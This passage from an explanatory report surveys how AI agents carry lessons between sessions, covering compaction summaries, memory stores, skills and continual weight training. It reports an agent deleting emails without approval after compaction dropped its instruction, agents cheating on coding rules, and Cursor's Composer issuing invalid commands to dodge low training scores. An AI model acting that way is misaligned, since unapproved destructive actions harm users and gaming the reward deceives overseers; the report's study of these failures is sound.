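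The plan to simplify was the agent's own idea. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after compaction an agent can't tell a plan it wrote itself from a fact it discovered. The paper also finds that most of the 29 sets of summary-writing instructions it surveyed from agent systems call for decisions and next steps. *RECAP* (2026) explains that each new summary draws on the previous summary and whatever has happened since, so a reason left out of the first summary is lost unless it comes up again.

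In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent suggest emails to delete from an inbox, with the instruction not to act until told. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a message such as "continue" arrived, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Restating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number only to 13, so the missing instruction wasn't the whole problem. In one session they describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam.

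In a larger test, mostly of open-weight models, summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions. For one set of conversations, they kept around 90% when the history was only 10,000 tokens long, but the share fell as the history grew because the summaries stayed about the same length. Wang and colleagues raised the share above 90% for long histories by using separate software to extract the instructions and attach them to the summary.

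More capable models write better summaries. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of what users had specified. The summaries omitted only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, such as "Don't touch the price cache." In a separate test with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one rule on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. The missing rules don't explain why agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

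These omissions had little effect on most test scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse with early compaction on PaperBench, in which agents reproduce AI research. It scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction started at 260,000 tokens or later. But its score hardly changed on ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from a compiled copy and its documentation. Salle and colleagues think this is because the goal of such a test stays fixed and the agent's work stays in files, so the agent can reread most of what a summary leaves out. They used only a few tasks from each test, but the explanation is plausible, and it makes ProgramBench a less clear measure of long-context ability. Anthropic's September system card uses it as one and reports that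 Claude Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, but some of that success may depend more on the files than on the context window.

Developers can train models to write better summaries, which is the purpose of *CompactionRL*. This is difficult, according to *RECAP*, because the score for a long task arrives only at the end. If the shop's program fails three compactions after a summary left out the supplier's limit, training provides only a weak signal about which summary was at fault. OpenAI has also tried to rely less on summaries. When it announced *GPT-6 Astra*, it introduced a new way for its coding agent Codex to preserve and retrieve material when the window fills. Opper describes this as keeping notes across windows.

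### What remains afterwards

A new session starts without even a summary of the last, unless software has saved one. The agent's changes to files remain, along with any messages it sent and notes it wrote. What the model had picked up from the user's corrections no longer affects what it does.

In principle, none of this has to be lost. The keys and values depend only on the text and the weights, so loading the full text into the same model again restores everything the model learned in the session. Reopening an old chat does roughly this, and some systems in Continual Learning Bench keep every earlier task in the context. The method works until the text no longer fits in the context window or takes too much compute to reread at every step. Someone also has to know which old session to open.

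## Notes and memory stores that carry lessons between sessions

A memory system brings notes from earlier sessions into the new one, so nobody has to know which old session to open.

### How a note gets from one session to the next

Memory systems differ in what triggers them to write a note. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024, the feature mostly saved notes on request, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In *Dreaming*, its announcement of a 2026 replacement, OpenAI acknowledged that using the feature could feel like talking to someone who had taken a few notes and forgotten the rest. Other systems write notes after every exchange, after every task, or once a session has been idle for some hours.

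The notes can come from the user, the model doing the work, or a second model that reads the session afterwards. Users know what they meant but have to stop and write it down. A second model can compare many sessions, but it has only the text. If a podcast host sighs and accepts a mediocre cut, for example, the transcript shows only that the host approved it.

A system can load a small file of notes in full at the start of every session. With a larger collection, it has to select which notes to load, and many systems use embeddings for this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for the new request and fetches the notes whose embeddings are closest. Other systems load only an index, and the model opens the notes that look relevant.

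Notes also need correcting and deleting. Deletion can take a lot of work because the same fact may be stored in several places. According to OpenAI's help pages, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete it from the saved memories, the memory summary, old chats, files and connected apps.

### A notepad the model rewrites

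The simplest design is a notepad. In Dynamic Cheatsheet (Suzgun et al., 2025), the model rewrites the whole notepad after each task, using its current notes and its latest attempt. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the model itself selects what to keep.

Suppose the podcast host complains about a slow opening, and the agent writes "cut the theme music to four seconds, drop the guest's thanks, start on the most surprising claim". Over the next six episodes, the notepad also fills up with advice on sound levels, adverts and chapter titles. The agent may shorten the older advice each time it rewrites the notepad, and the line about openings may end up as "keep openings engaging". That is too general to help, because the agent presumably thought the slow opening was engaging when it made it.

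Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this tendency brevity bias. They cite research in which a model repeatedly improved its instructions for writing software tests and kept arriving at lines like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

They also describe a much more abrupt loss. AppWorld is a test in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps, such as email and a file system. After 60 steps, the notes kept by Dynamic Cheatsheet had reached 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens. Accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes. This is a single case, and it helps to motivate the researchers' own alternative, but they also ran a controlled comparison that supports the point.

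### Extracting facts and fetching the nearest ones

Mem0, a commercial memory system, stores many short memories in a database, so it doesn't have to rewrite them all at once (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025). After each message and reply, a language model receives that exchange, the ten messages before it and a summary of the whole conversation, and extracts facts that seem worth keeping. For each fact, the software fetches the ten most similar memories. The model then adds the fact, updates an existing memory, deletes a memory that the fact contradicts, or does nothing. A variant stores facts as links between people, places and things. It marks a contradicted link as invalid instead of deleting it, so the system can still answer questions about the past.

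Chhikara and colleagues tested their product, Mem0, on LOCOMO, a set of ten long conversations with about 200 questions on each. Another language model judged the answers. Mem0 scored 66.9% and the variant 68.4%, while a model that read the entire conversation scored 72.9%. Reading the entire conversation was slower, with 95% of answers arriving within 17 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for Mem0. It also used about 26,000 tokens per question, compared with 1,764. Fetching raw passages from the conversation, without extracting facts first, scored 61% at best. ChatGPT's memory feature at the time scored 52.9%, and did especially badly on questions about time because most of its notes had no dates.

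LOCOMO tests only recall, and using the same database to improve an agent's work is harder. The host's complaint might be stored as "host found the opening of episode 212 too slow", which is accurate but too specific to apply to other episodes. The following week, the agent is asked for a first cut of an interview with a tax lawyer. The memories closest to that request may well be about tax, lawyers and earlier first cuts rather than slow openings. Attaching a likely future question to each lesson, as Tablan and colleagues did, should make the complaint easier to find. But neither a model nor a person can be sure from one complaint whether the host dislikes slow openings in general or only disliked that one.

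### A playbook of separate entries

Zhang and colleagues designed Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, to keep detailed lessons without rewriting them. It stores them in a playbook made of separate bullets. Each bullet has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counters for how often it has helped and how often it has done harm. The playbook changes as follows:

1. A model in the role of Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context window, and marks which bullets were useful or misleading.
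2. A Reflector examines the attempt, along with any error messages, test results or correct answers, and works out what lessons follow. It can refine them over several rounds, up to five in the main experiments.
3. A Curator turns the lessons into a small set of proposed bullets.
4. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, merges these into the playbook. It appends new bullets and updates existing ones in place.
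5. The software compares the bullets' embeddings and removes near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the playbook gets too long.

In the main experiments, the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played all three roles, so a stronger model couldn't pass knowledge to a weaker one through the notes. The table gives average scores out of 100 for agents that updated their notes during the test. The finance tasks involve labelling items in company accounts and calculating with financial formulas.

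| Notes | AppWorld, no answers supplied | Finance, answers supplied | Finance, no answers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 51.9 | 71.8 | 65.4 |
| ACE | 59.5 | 76.6 | 72.9 |

ACE's AppWorld score slightly overstates its performance, because the playbook had already been run on a set of training tasks. Without that training, ACE scored 56.1. Its lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet also came entirely from the harder half of the test. On the ordinary tasks, Dynamic Cheatsheet did slightly better, averaging 62.2 to ACE's 61.6.

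The controlled comparison is better evidence for separate bullets. After practice on the training set, ACE raised the average on the ordinary tasks by 17.0 points. Without the piecemeal updates, the gain shrank to 3.6 points.

Notes helped most when the agent could reliably tell success from failure. In AppWorld, code either runs or produces an error, so the agent can learn a lot without anyone's help. Labelling company accounts gives no such signal, and when nobody supplied the right labels, ACE's accuracy on that task was 67.3%, compared with 70.7% without notes. Occasional bad advice did less damage. When the researchers made the Reflector give harmful advice at every fifth step, ACE still scored 76.1%, compared with 78.3% without it. ACE fell below the no-notes level only when every step was corrupted.

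Zhang and colleagues think models benefit from long, detailed notes more than people do, but their results are less clear. On the accounts task, a limit of 10,000 tokens worked as well as one of 100,000. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), the system also learns from experience how to format and keep its notes. These ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and the system needed 4.8 times fewer practice attempts than ACE to reach a higher training accuracy.

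For the podcast, a playbook bullet might read "start on the guest's most surprising claim". Suppose it helps with fifty episodes, and the counter records fifty successes. Then other shows adopt the same trick and listeners get tired of it, but the agent receives only a remark from the host that the latest opening "feels a bit familiar". The Reflector has to connect that remark with its most successful bullet, and even then the harmful counter rises only to one. An agent that relied on these totals would keep using the outdated bullet despite the new evidence. Asawa and colleagues saw systems that similarly kept relying on early beliefs when their database changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could add checks for contradictions and periodically remove outdated entries, but the host's remark doesn't clearly contradict anything.

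### Saved skills

A skill is a document with instructions for one kind of job. It covers when to use the procedure, what steps to follow and what information the model needs, and it may come with scripts the model can run. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex load a skill when a user asks for it or the model selects it as relevant.

In *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), skills written by people helped an agent more than skills written by models. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 20 kinds of task, such as filling in court forms and checking software for known vulnerabilities. It succeeded 10.2% of the time without skills and 74.5% with skills written by people. With skills written by models, average success was between 27% and 31%, depending on how the models wrote them. The best pairing of model and method reached 38.8%. Zhong and colleagues chose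 tasks that were hard without a skill and solvable with a good one, so the gap between no skills and human-written skills is probably wider than it would be in ordinary work.

The researchers also had models revise their skills over several rounds on three office tasks. When a model reviewed its own attempts, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply, but it kept rising through the fourth round when the model could question a teacher who had seen the human-written skill. In another small test on the same tasks, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 23.3% when the model saw three worked cases instead of one. The researchers think the model wrote broader, shallower advice to cover all three. A rigid procedure can also do harm. On two tasks, tidying files and running a temperature simulation, the agent did worse with skills written by any of the methods than with no skill at all.

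*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a skill library adds anything to a plain record of earlier tasks and feedback. Across law, finance and healthcare, two models averaged 46.5 points out of 100 when they started each task afresh, 56.9 with the plain record, and 56.8 with a library of skills that they maintained themselves. Skills helped most with repeatable procedures and exact output formats, while the plain record was often better for open-ended questions. The similar scores suggest that most of the improvement came from having the earlier feedback at all. Skills would still be useful over months of work, because a plain record would outgrow the context window.

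A skill for podcast openings could tell the agent to list the guest's claims, pick the most surprising, reach it within twenty seconds and check the sound levels. A document can spell out all of this except how to choose the claim. The host wants one that would surprise people who have heard two hundred episodes, and can probably recognise such a claim but not define it. The right length for a pause is also hard to write down, because a second of silence can sound thoughtful after one answer and like a technical fault after another. Before-and-after clips would convey some of this to a model that can process audio, but Zhong and colleagues found that models write skills almost entirely as plain instructions. A third of the human-written skills included scripts, compared with about 1% or less of those written by models.

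### What assistants and agents saved in late 2026

The main products combine these designs. The table summarises what the companies' documents describe.

| System | What it saves | When it writes | What a later session receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Personal facts, preferences, projects and constraints | In the background, from many past chats | Relevant context from the combined memory |
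| Claude Code | Build commands, findings from debugging, preferences | During a session, if the model judges a note useful | The start of an index file, and other notes if the model opens them |
| Codex | Preferences, recurring workflows, conventions, known pitfalls | In the background, once a session has been idle | A summary of the saved notes |
| Claude Managed Agents | An agent's notes, which a later job can reorganise | During sessions, with reorganisation as a separate job | Whichever collection of notes the developer attaches |

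According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index of its notes, whichever comes first. The notes are ordinary text files on the user's computer, so the user can edit or delete them. In Codex, users have to switch memory on, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. *Codex CLI Memories* (2026) reports that a small model summarises a session after it has been idle for six hours, and another pass merges the summaries into shared files.

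Neither company treats these notes as fully dependable. Anthropic describes them as context that the model tries to follow but isn't guaranteed to. OpenAI tells teams to keep any rule that must always apply in the project's instruction files. Its guide *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* also recommends keeping decisions and working notes in files where a person can see each change, so that long sessions don't "quietly accumulate vague impressions".

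Anthropic's *Dreams* says that when an agent writes notes one at a time, the collection gathers "duplicates, contradictions, and stale entries" over many sessions. A dream is a separate job in which a model rereads the collection and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new, tidier collection. This carries the same risks as other wholesale rewriting, but the job leaves the original untouched, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. The developer still has to notice if a useful note, such as the line about the podcast's openings, is missing. Anthropic launched the feature as a research preview in spring 2026, and it was still one in October, according to the notes *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*.

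Most people get AI memory through an ordinary chatbot. Vonk (2026) reports in *Which AI assistant?* that Claude's memory is on by default, even for free users, and that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini also have memory, though Gemini's requires a personal account and the right setting. In August 2026, Anthropic began sharing Claude's memory between chats and Cowork, its agent for office work, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*.

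OpenAI also uses the word "dreaming" for the background process that writes ChatGPT's memory. In its example of a stale note, a user who has returned to California asks for a takeaway dinner and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore. The new version is supposed to change "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore" when the trip ends. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's own scores. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy on questions affected by the passage of time from 52.2% to 75.1%.

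These are large improvements in a year, but ChatGPT still failed to follow a preference in more than a quarter of the tests. The note about the trip is also easy to fix when it goes stale, because the trip has an end date, but nobody can know in advance when the podcast's audience will get tired of an opening.

### Whether better models write better notes

People who prefer notes to weight updates can reply that many of these failures come from the models that write and read the notes. A better model should apply a complaint about episode 212 to other episodes where it is relevant, keep the useful detail when it shortens a file, and recheck old rules sooner.

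Comparisons between weak and strong models partly support this. On the accounts task, with correct answers available for practice, ACE raised accuracy by 2.4 points for Llama 3.3 70B and by 7.2 to 7.6 points for three stronger models. Zhang and colleagues attributed the smaller gain to weaker models producing noisier reflections. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the weakest of their three models, saved more skills than the others and reused them less. OpenAI's rising scores also fit the argument, although the company changed the whole memory system, not only the model.

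The advantage is harder to find among models that are already good. Using GPT-5.1 instead of DeepSeek-V3.1 as ACE's Reflector improved the result by only 0.2 points. In SkillLearnBench, skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 led to an average success rate of 31.0%, and those written by the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 to 31.1%. Google's mid-range and top models both scored 31.7%. In ContinualSkillBench, working through tasks in sequence and saving skills added an average of 7.0 points for GPT-4o, 8.4 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 6.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. Stronger models start from higher scores and have less room to improve, so these figures may understate their ability to learn. None of the experiments included GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, which may well learn better.

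Better models could also ask better questions. A good junior editor who hears that an opening is too slow will ask which part dragged. Zhong and colleagues tried something similar with their teacher, with mixed results. Sonnet 4.6's skills for office work improved steadily over four rounds of writing with the teacher's help. But across all the tasks and models, with fewer rounds, the method averaged 27.5%, no better than writing a skill in one go. The teacher also had a correct skill to consult when it answered, which a podcast host wouldn't have.

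## Changing the model's weights after it is deployed

A saved note helps only if the software fetches it and the model applies it. A lesson in the weights needs neither step, because the weights shape every token the model produces. Weights can also hold tacit knowledge, such as how long to pause after a guest's best line, and models already learn a great deal of it in training. The difficulty is adding another lesson after release, using only the experience from a normal working week, without damaging earlier lessons.

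### How a new lesson damages an old one

A model with two weights is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. It multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results, so with weights w and input x it predicts w·x. Suppose w = (1, 0). For the input (1, 0), the model correctly predicts 1. Then a new case arrives with input (1, 1) and target 0. The model again predicts 1, which is wrong.

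Gradient descent corrects the weights with the rule

w ← w − η (w·x − t) x

where t is the target and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.5, the new weights are (1, 0) − 0.5 × 1 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). The model now correctly predicts 0 for the new case, but its answer to the old one has dropped from 1 to 0.5. This damage was avoidable, since the weights (1, −1) give the right answer to both. But the step took account only of the new case, and it changed a weight that the old case also depends on.

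Replay, or practising old cases alongside new ones, repairs the damage. A step on the old case gives (0.75, −0.5), and then a step on the new case gives (0.625, −0.625). The new answer is right again, and the old one has risen to 0.625. Each further pair of steps removes a quarter of the remaining error, so after ten pairs the old answer is about 0.97.

Replay is harder with a language model, because the old cases include everything it learned in training. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a model has to rehearse more material as its experience grows. Developers also train models in several rounds, such as for general knowledge and for following instructions, and replay has to protect the results of each.

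### What a working week provides

Reinforcement learning needs scores, and people at work seldom give many. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts a task several times, and each attempt's credit is its score minus the group's average. Suppose a podcast agent makes eight versions of an opening, and the host's approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0. Few hosts would review all eight, but if one did and approved a single version, that version would get 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 and each of the others would get −0.125. If the host rejected all eight, they would all get zero and the model would learn nothing.

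A single score also doesn't identify which part of an attempt was wrong. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so when an opening is rejected, its well-chosen music is penalized as much as its slow introduction.

Lin and colleagues warn that repeated training on something as narrow as one user's message can damage a model's general abilities. For example, repeated training on one complaint about episode 212 might produce an agent that cuts every pause from every interview.

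### Training only the weights a lesson needs

In the two-weight example, freezing the first weight and training only the second would avoid the damage. The second weight would approach −1, the new answer would approach 0, and the old answer would stay at 1.

Lin and colleagues tried something similar in a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots, of which the model uses only a few for each token. When new material arrives, software counts which slots the model uses and gives each a score:

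score = (slot's share of the lookups) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

Here B is the number of background batches, which are samples of ordinary training text, and b is the number that use the slot. The researchers set B to 1,000. A slot that receives 2% of the lookups and is used in nine background batches scores 0.02 × log(1001/10), or about 0.09. A slot that receives 5% of the lookups but is used in 999 background batches scores only about 0.00005. Because nearly every batch uses it, it is probably used for something general, such as grammar. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main test.

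In that test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. The researchers rephrased each fact enough times to fill a training batch. The model's score on a different set of questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With their method, sparse memory finetuning, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts about as well as it did with the other two methods.

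Developers would normally have to build such a table into a model from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that are already trained. It also finds little forgetting, while ordinary training severely damaged mathematical reasoning. But both papers mostly test facts, which a model can keep in notes instead. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to extend the method to skills such as coding. A host's taste may be harder to isolate, since it probably depends on many of the same weights as the model's general sense of what makes a good story.

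### Using the model as its own teacher

A model often does better work with an example in its context window, as Patel's did after he rewrote a few paragraphs. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use that temporary improvement to train the weights. Their method runs the same model as both a student and a teacher. The student receives only the task and writes an answer. The teacher also receives an expert's demonstration and computes the probability it would have given each token of the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

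In its simplest form, the training signal for a token y is

log(π(y | x, c) / π(y | x))

where π is the model's probability for the token, x is the task and the answer so far, and c is the demonstration. If the teacher gives a token a 60% chance and the student gives it 20%, the signal is log 3, about 1.1, and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it only 5%, the signal is about −1.4 and the token becomes less probable. Because the student practises on its own answers, its habits change less than they would if it imitated someone else's text. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the teacher stayed about half as far from the original model as a model trained directly on the demonstrations.

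Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. The model kept its earlier skills when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary training on demonstrations, each skill got worse once training moved on to the next. They also used self-distillation to teach a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It then answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary training on questions and answers, and 91% when software gave the right article to a model without this extra training.

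The method took about four times as long as ordinary training, and its results depend on how well the model learns from context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary training with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion. It also needs good demonstrations, such as Patel's rewritten paragraphs; a remark that an opening feels slow would not qualify. The researchers leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

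*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) replaces the demonstration with feedback. In one example, the model wrote a function to return all the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Adding this feedback to the model's context changed the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in its original answer, mainly those that set the end of the range.

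They tested this on 131 competitive programming problems, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. An 8-billion-weight model's score rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. When they compared kinds of feedback, the model reached 39.9% with error messages and test results alone, and 48.3% when one of its own correct solutions was added. A podcast agent that has never made an opening the host likes would have no successful attempt to learn from.

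Training can also fail when a model teaches itself. When the teacher's weights followed the student's immediately, training eventually broke down, and the best score was 36.1%, compared with 49.3% when the teacher changed slowly. Even the slower version caused some forgetting. The model's average on unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4, and its creative-writing score fell from 13.7 to 11.1.

### Models that write their own training material

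A model can also expand a small amount of training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), a model called SEAL reads a passage and writes out its implications, which the researchers call a self-edit. Software trains a copy of the model on the self-edit, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the text. If a self-edit improves the answers, training makes SEAL more likely to write similar ones.

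Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Adding self-edits from the unimproved model raised it to 39.7%, and adding SEAL's self-edits instead raised it to 47.0%, slightly higher than with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But when SEAL was trained on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse.

The procedure is also slow. Testing a self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, and a round of training used 50 passages with five self-edits each, so a round would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time. Each passage needs questions with known answers. Someone could write those for a safety manual, but it is hard to see what questions would work for the remark that an opening "feels a bit familiar".

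Google's researchers combined self-written material with protection against forgetting. In November 2025, Behrouz and Mirrokni, in *Introducing Nested Learning*, proposed treating a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, build on a model of this kind whose parts update at different rates. A fast part might change every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. Before the fast part changes, the model stops taking new input and "sleeps", in two stages:

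1. In consolidation, software adds a small set of new weights to the slower part. It trains only those, so that the model will still behave as before once the fast part has changed.
2. In dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. As in SEAL, software trains copies of the model on this material and rewards whatever improves them. The researchers also mix in randomly chosen, unrelated parts of the network, in the hope of finding new connections.

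On the passages Zweiger and colleagues used, the best sleep version scored 48.9%, compared with 46.7% for SEAL in the same test. Without dreaming it scored 35.7%, so the self-written material accounted for most of the gain. Consolidation mattered more when a model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages it hadn't seen in training. A model that relied on its context window lost most of what it had learned, while one with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

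Some of the other gains are small or uncertain. On a set of visual puzzles, the sleep method scored 80% and SEAL 72.5%. SEAL's score represents 29 successes out of 40 (five self-edits on each of eight puzzles), and 80% of 40 would be only three more. Each consolidation also uses up spare weights. The researchers suggest setting these aside in advance, but they don't show what happens after a year of daily sleep, when few might be left.

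### Learning while reading

In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) change the model's weights while it reads. After every 1,000 tokens, the software checks how well the model predicted them and takes one gradient step. It updates only some of the weights in the last quarter of the layers, and keeps a fixed set of weights alongside them to protect older knowledge. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so the model can retain anything earlier only in the changed weights.

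This works only because the developers prepare the model for it during the original training. They run the same updates on practice texts and choose starting weights that predict well after those updates. In a small demonstration, models without this preparation gained little from the method. At 128,000 tokens, the prepared model processed text 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention and predicted it slightly better.

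But its memory for exact details was very poor. When the researchers hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens of text, a model with full attention found it 99% of the time and their model 6%. A model like this would probably forget a supplier's exact request limit. The experiments also covered only one long text at a time. For the learning to last, an operator would have to save the changed weights and load them for the next session, and nobody has shown what happens to them after months of mixed work. Training the model on short texts also took 3.4 times as long as usual.

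### Separate memories for separate customers

To store each employer's preferences in the weights, a provider would need a separate version of the model for each employer. Alibaba's Qwen model has 235 billion weights, which take up 470 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, so full copies for 1,000 customers would take up 470 terabytes. Separate copies would also prevent the provider from saving money by processing many customers' requests together on the same weights.

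*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by leaving the model's weights frozen. Instead, the method trains a small set of keys and values, like those the model would store after reading a collection of documents. The model generates questions and answers about short sections of the documents. Training then adjusts the keys and values until the model answers as it would with the relevant section in its context window. Software loads the resulting file, called a Cartridge, at the start of a session.

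On average across the tests, Cartridges matched the quality of reading the documents in full while using 38.6 times less memory. One held a 484,000-token textbook, nearly four times the size of the model's context window. Enlarging the Cartridges lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge only from 54.7% to 54.3%, while storing the same material with LoRA lowered it to 45.3%.

Making a Cartridge took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, for a model with only 8 billion weights. Making a new one every night for each of 1,000 customers would take 4,000 chip-hours, or 167 chips running around the clock. Making one for each week's work and loading several together might be cheaper. The researchers found that pairs made separately could answer questions about both sets of documents, but they didn't test fifty at once, or whether a later Cartridge would override an outdated preference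 in an earlier one.

Separate files also help with privacy, because the provider can delete a customer's Cartridge if that customer leaves. Removing one fact from shared weights is much harder. Even in the memory table that Lin and colleagues designed to keep lessons apart, a single trivia fact typically involved 100 to 500 slots.

### Learning from everyone at once

A company can avoid the cost of separate weights by training one model on all its users' reactions. Cursor, which makes an AI programming editor, does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) gives example scores of 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and zero for no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so it scores better than no suggestion only when p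 is above 25%. Cursor took about two hours to release a new version and collect enough reactions for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor overcame most of the obstacles because it had many users and clear feedback. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, each suggestion was short, and programmers reacted within seconds. By contrast, a podcast editor works on a few episodes a month, and the host's reaction applies to an hour of audio.

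Cursor's pooled training also teaches the model what programmers in general accept, which may not be what a particular employer wants. Suppose 900 of 1,000 podcast hosts like a fast opening and 100 prefer a slow one. If nothing in the context window distinguishes the two groups, a model trained on all their reactions does best by always proposing a fast opening. It will please 900 hosts and annoy the other 100 every week, however much more data it collects. To serve both groups, it needs information about which host it is working for, which has to come from a note, a Cartridge or separate weights.

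Tandon and colleagues similarly contrast a chatbot that a company retrains every hour, which is the same for every user at any moment, with a person, whose brain learns from one life. Pooling many users' experience in one model works better for lessons that apply everywhere. If thousands of coding agents delete caches and cause failures, a shared model could learn to check why a cache exists before removing it. It shouldn't learn one shop's arrangement with its supplier, which would be useless to most other customers and might be confidential.

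### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers normally test a model before release, and customers then use the same weights that passed the tests. If the weights keep changing, those results describe an earlier version. If 1,000 customers each had their own copy of the model, updated nightly, the company would have 365,000 versions a year to check.

Training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model on medical questions using only the final answers. With ordinary training, its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its responses became 29% shorter because it had learned to reason less. An automatic test would catch a drop that large but might miss a rarer change, such as an agent that stops asking permission to delete files because its user has always said yes.

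Live feedback also gives a model chances to find loopholes. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Cursor described one that its coding agent, Composer, found while being updated as often as every five hours. Cursor had been excluding from training any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Its staff could spot the pattern across many users, which would be harder if the habit had developed in one customer's private copy. Users could also deliberately teach a model bad behaviour, for instance by rewarding it whenever it ignored a safety rule.

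A company can reduce these risks by running a standard set of tests on every version, keeping old weights to go back to, and limiting each update to a small, removable part. Keeping the weights fixed doesn't remove the problem, because notes can also change an agent's behaviour after release. But notes are easier to correct, because a manager can read one that says "never ask before deleting" and delete it, while nobody can yet read changed weights that way.

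### The case for never stopping

Some researchers think it is a mistake to separate training a model from using it. In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that the world is vastly larger than any agent, so no agent can store the best action for every situation. It has to rely on approximations, and it can make better ones if it keeps adapting to the part of the world it currently faces. They argue that agents will still need to adapt as computers get bigger, partly because those computers are also part of the world. On Patel's podcast in September 2025, Sutton said that an agent able to learn this way would need no special training phase, just as animals have none.

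Tandon and colleagues found some support for this. Their model predicted text better than the full-attention model even in the first 1,000 tokens, before any updates. They suggest that its starting weights only had to suit the text immediately ahead, since later updates would adapt them to the rest, while a fixed model's weights have to suit all of it.

The argument is strongest for work that keeps changing, such as following a podcast audience's taste. But it doesn't show that the weights have to change, because a model with fixed weights can also adapt through its context window and its notes. Whether those are enough depends on how much of a job's knowledge fits into them. Continual training also has a drawback, which Sutton and other researchers reported in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). Standard networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lost their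 ability to learn new ones. The researchers largely prevented this by repeatedly resetting a few little-used units, but they tested networks far smaller than today's language models.

### What the laboratories have released

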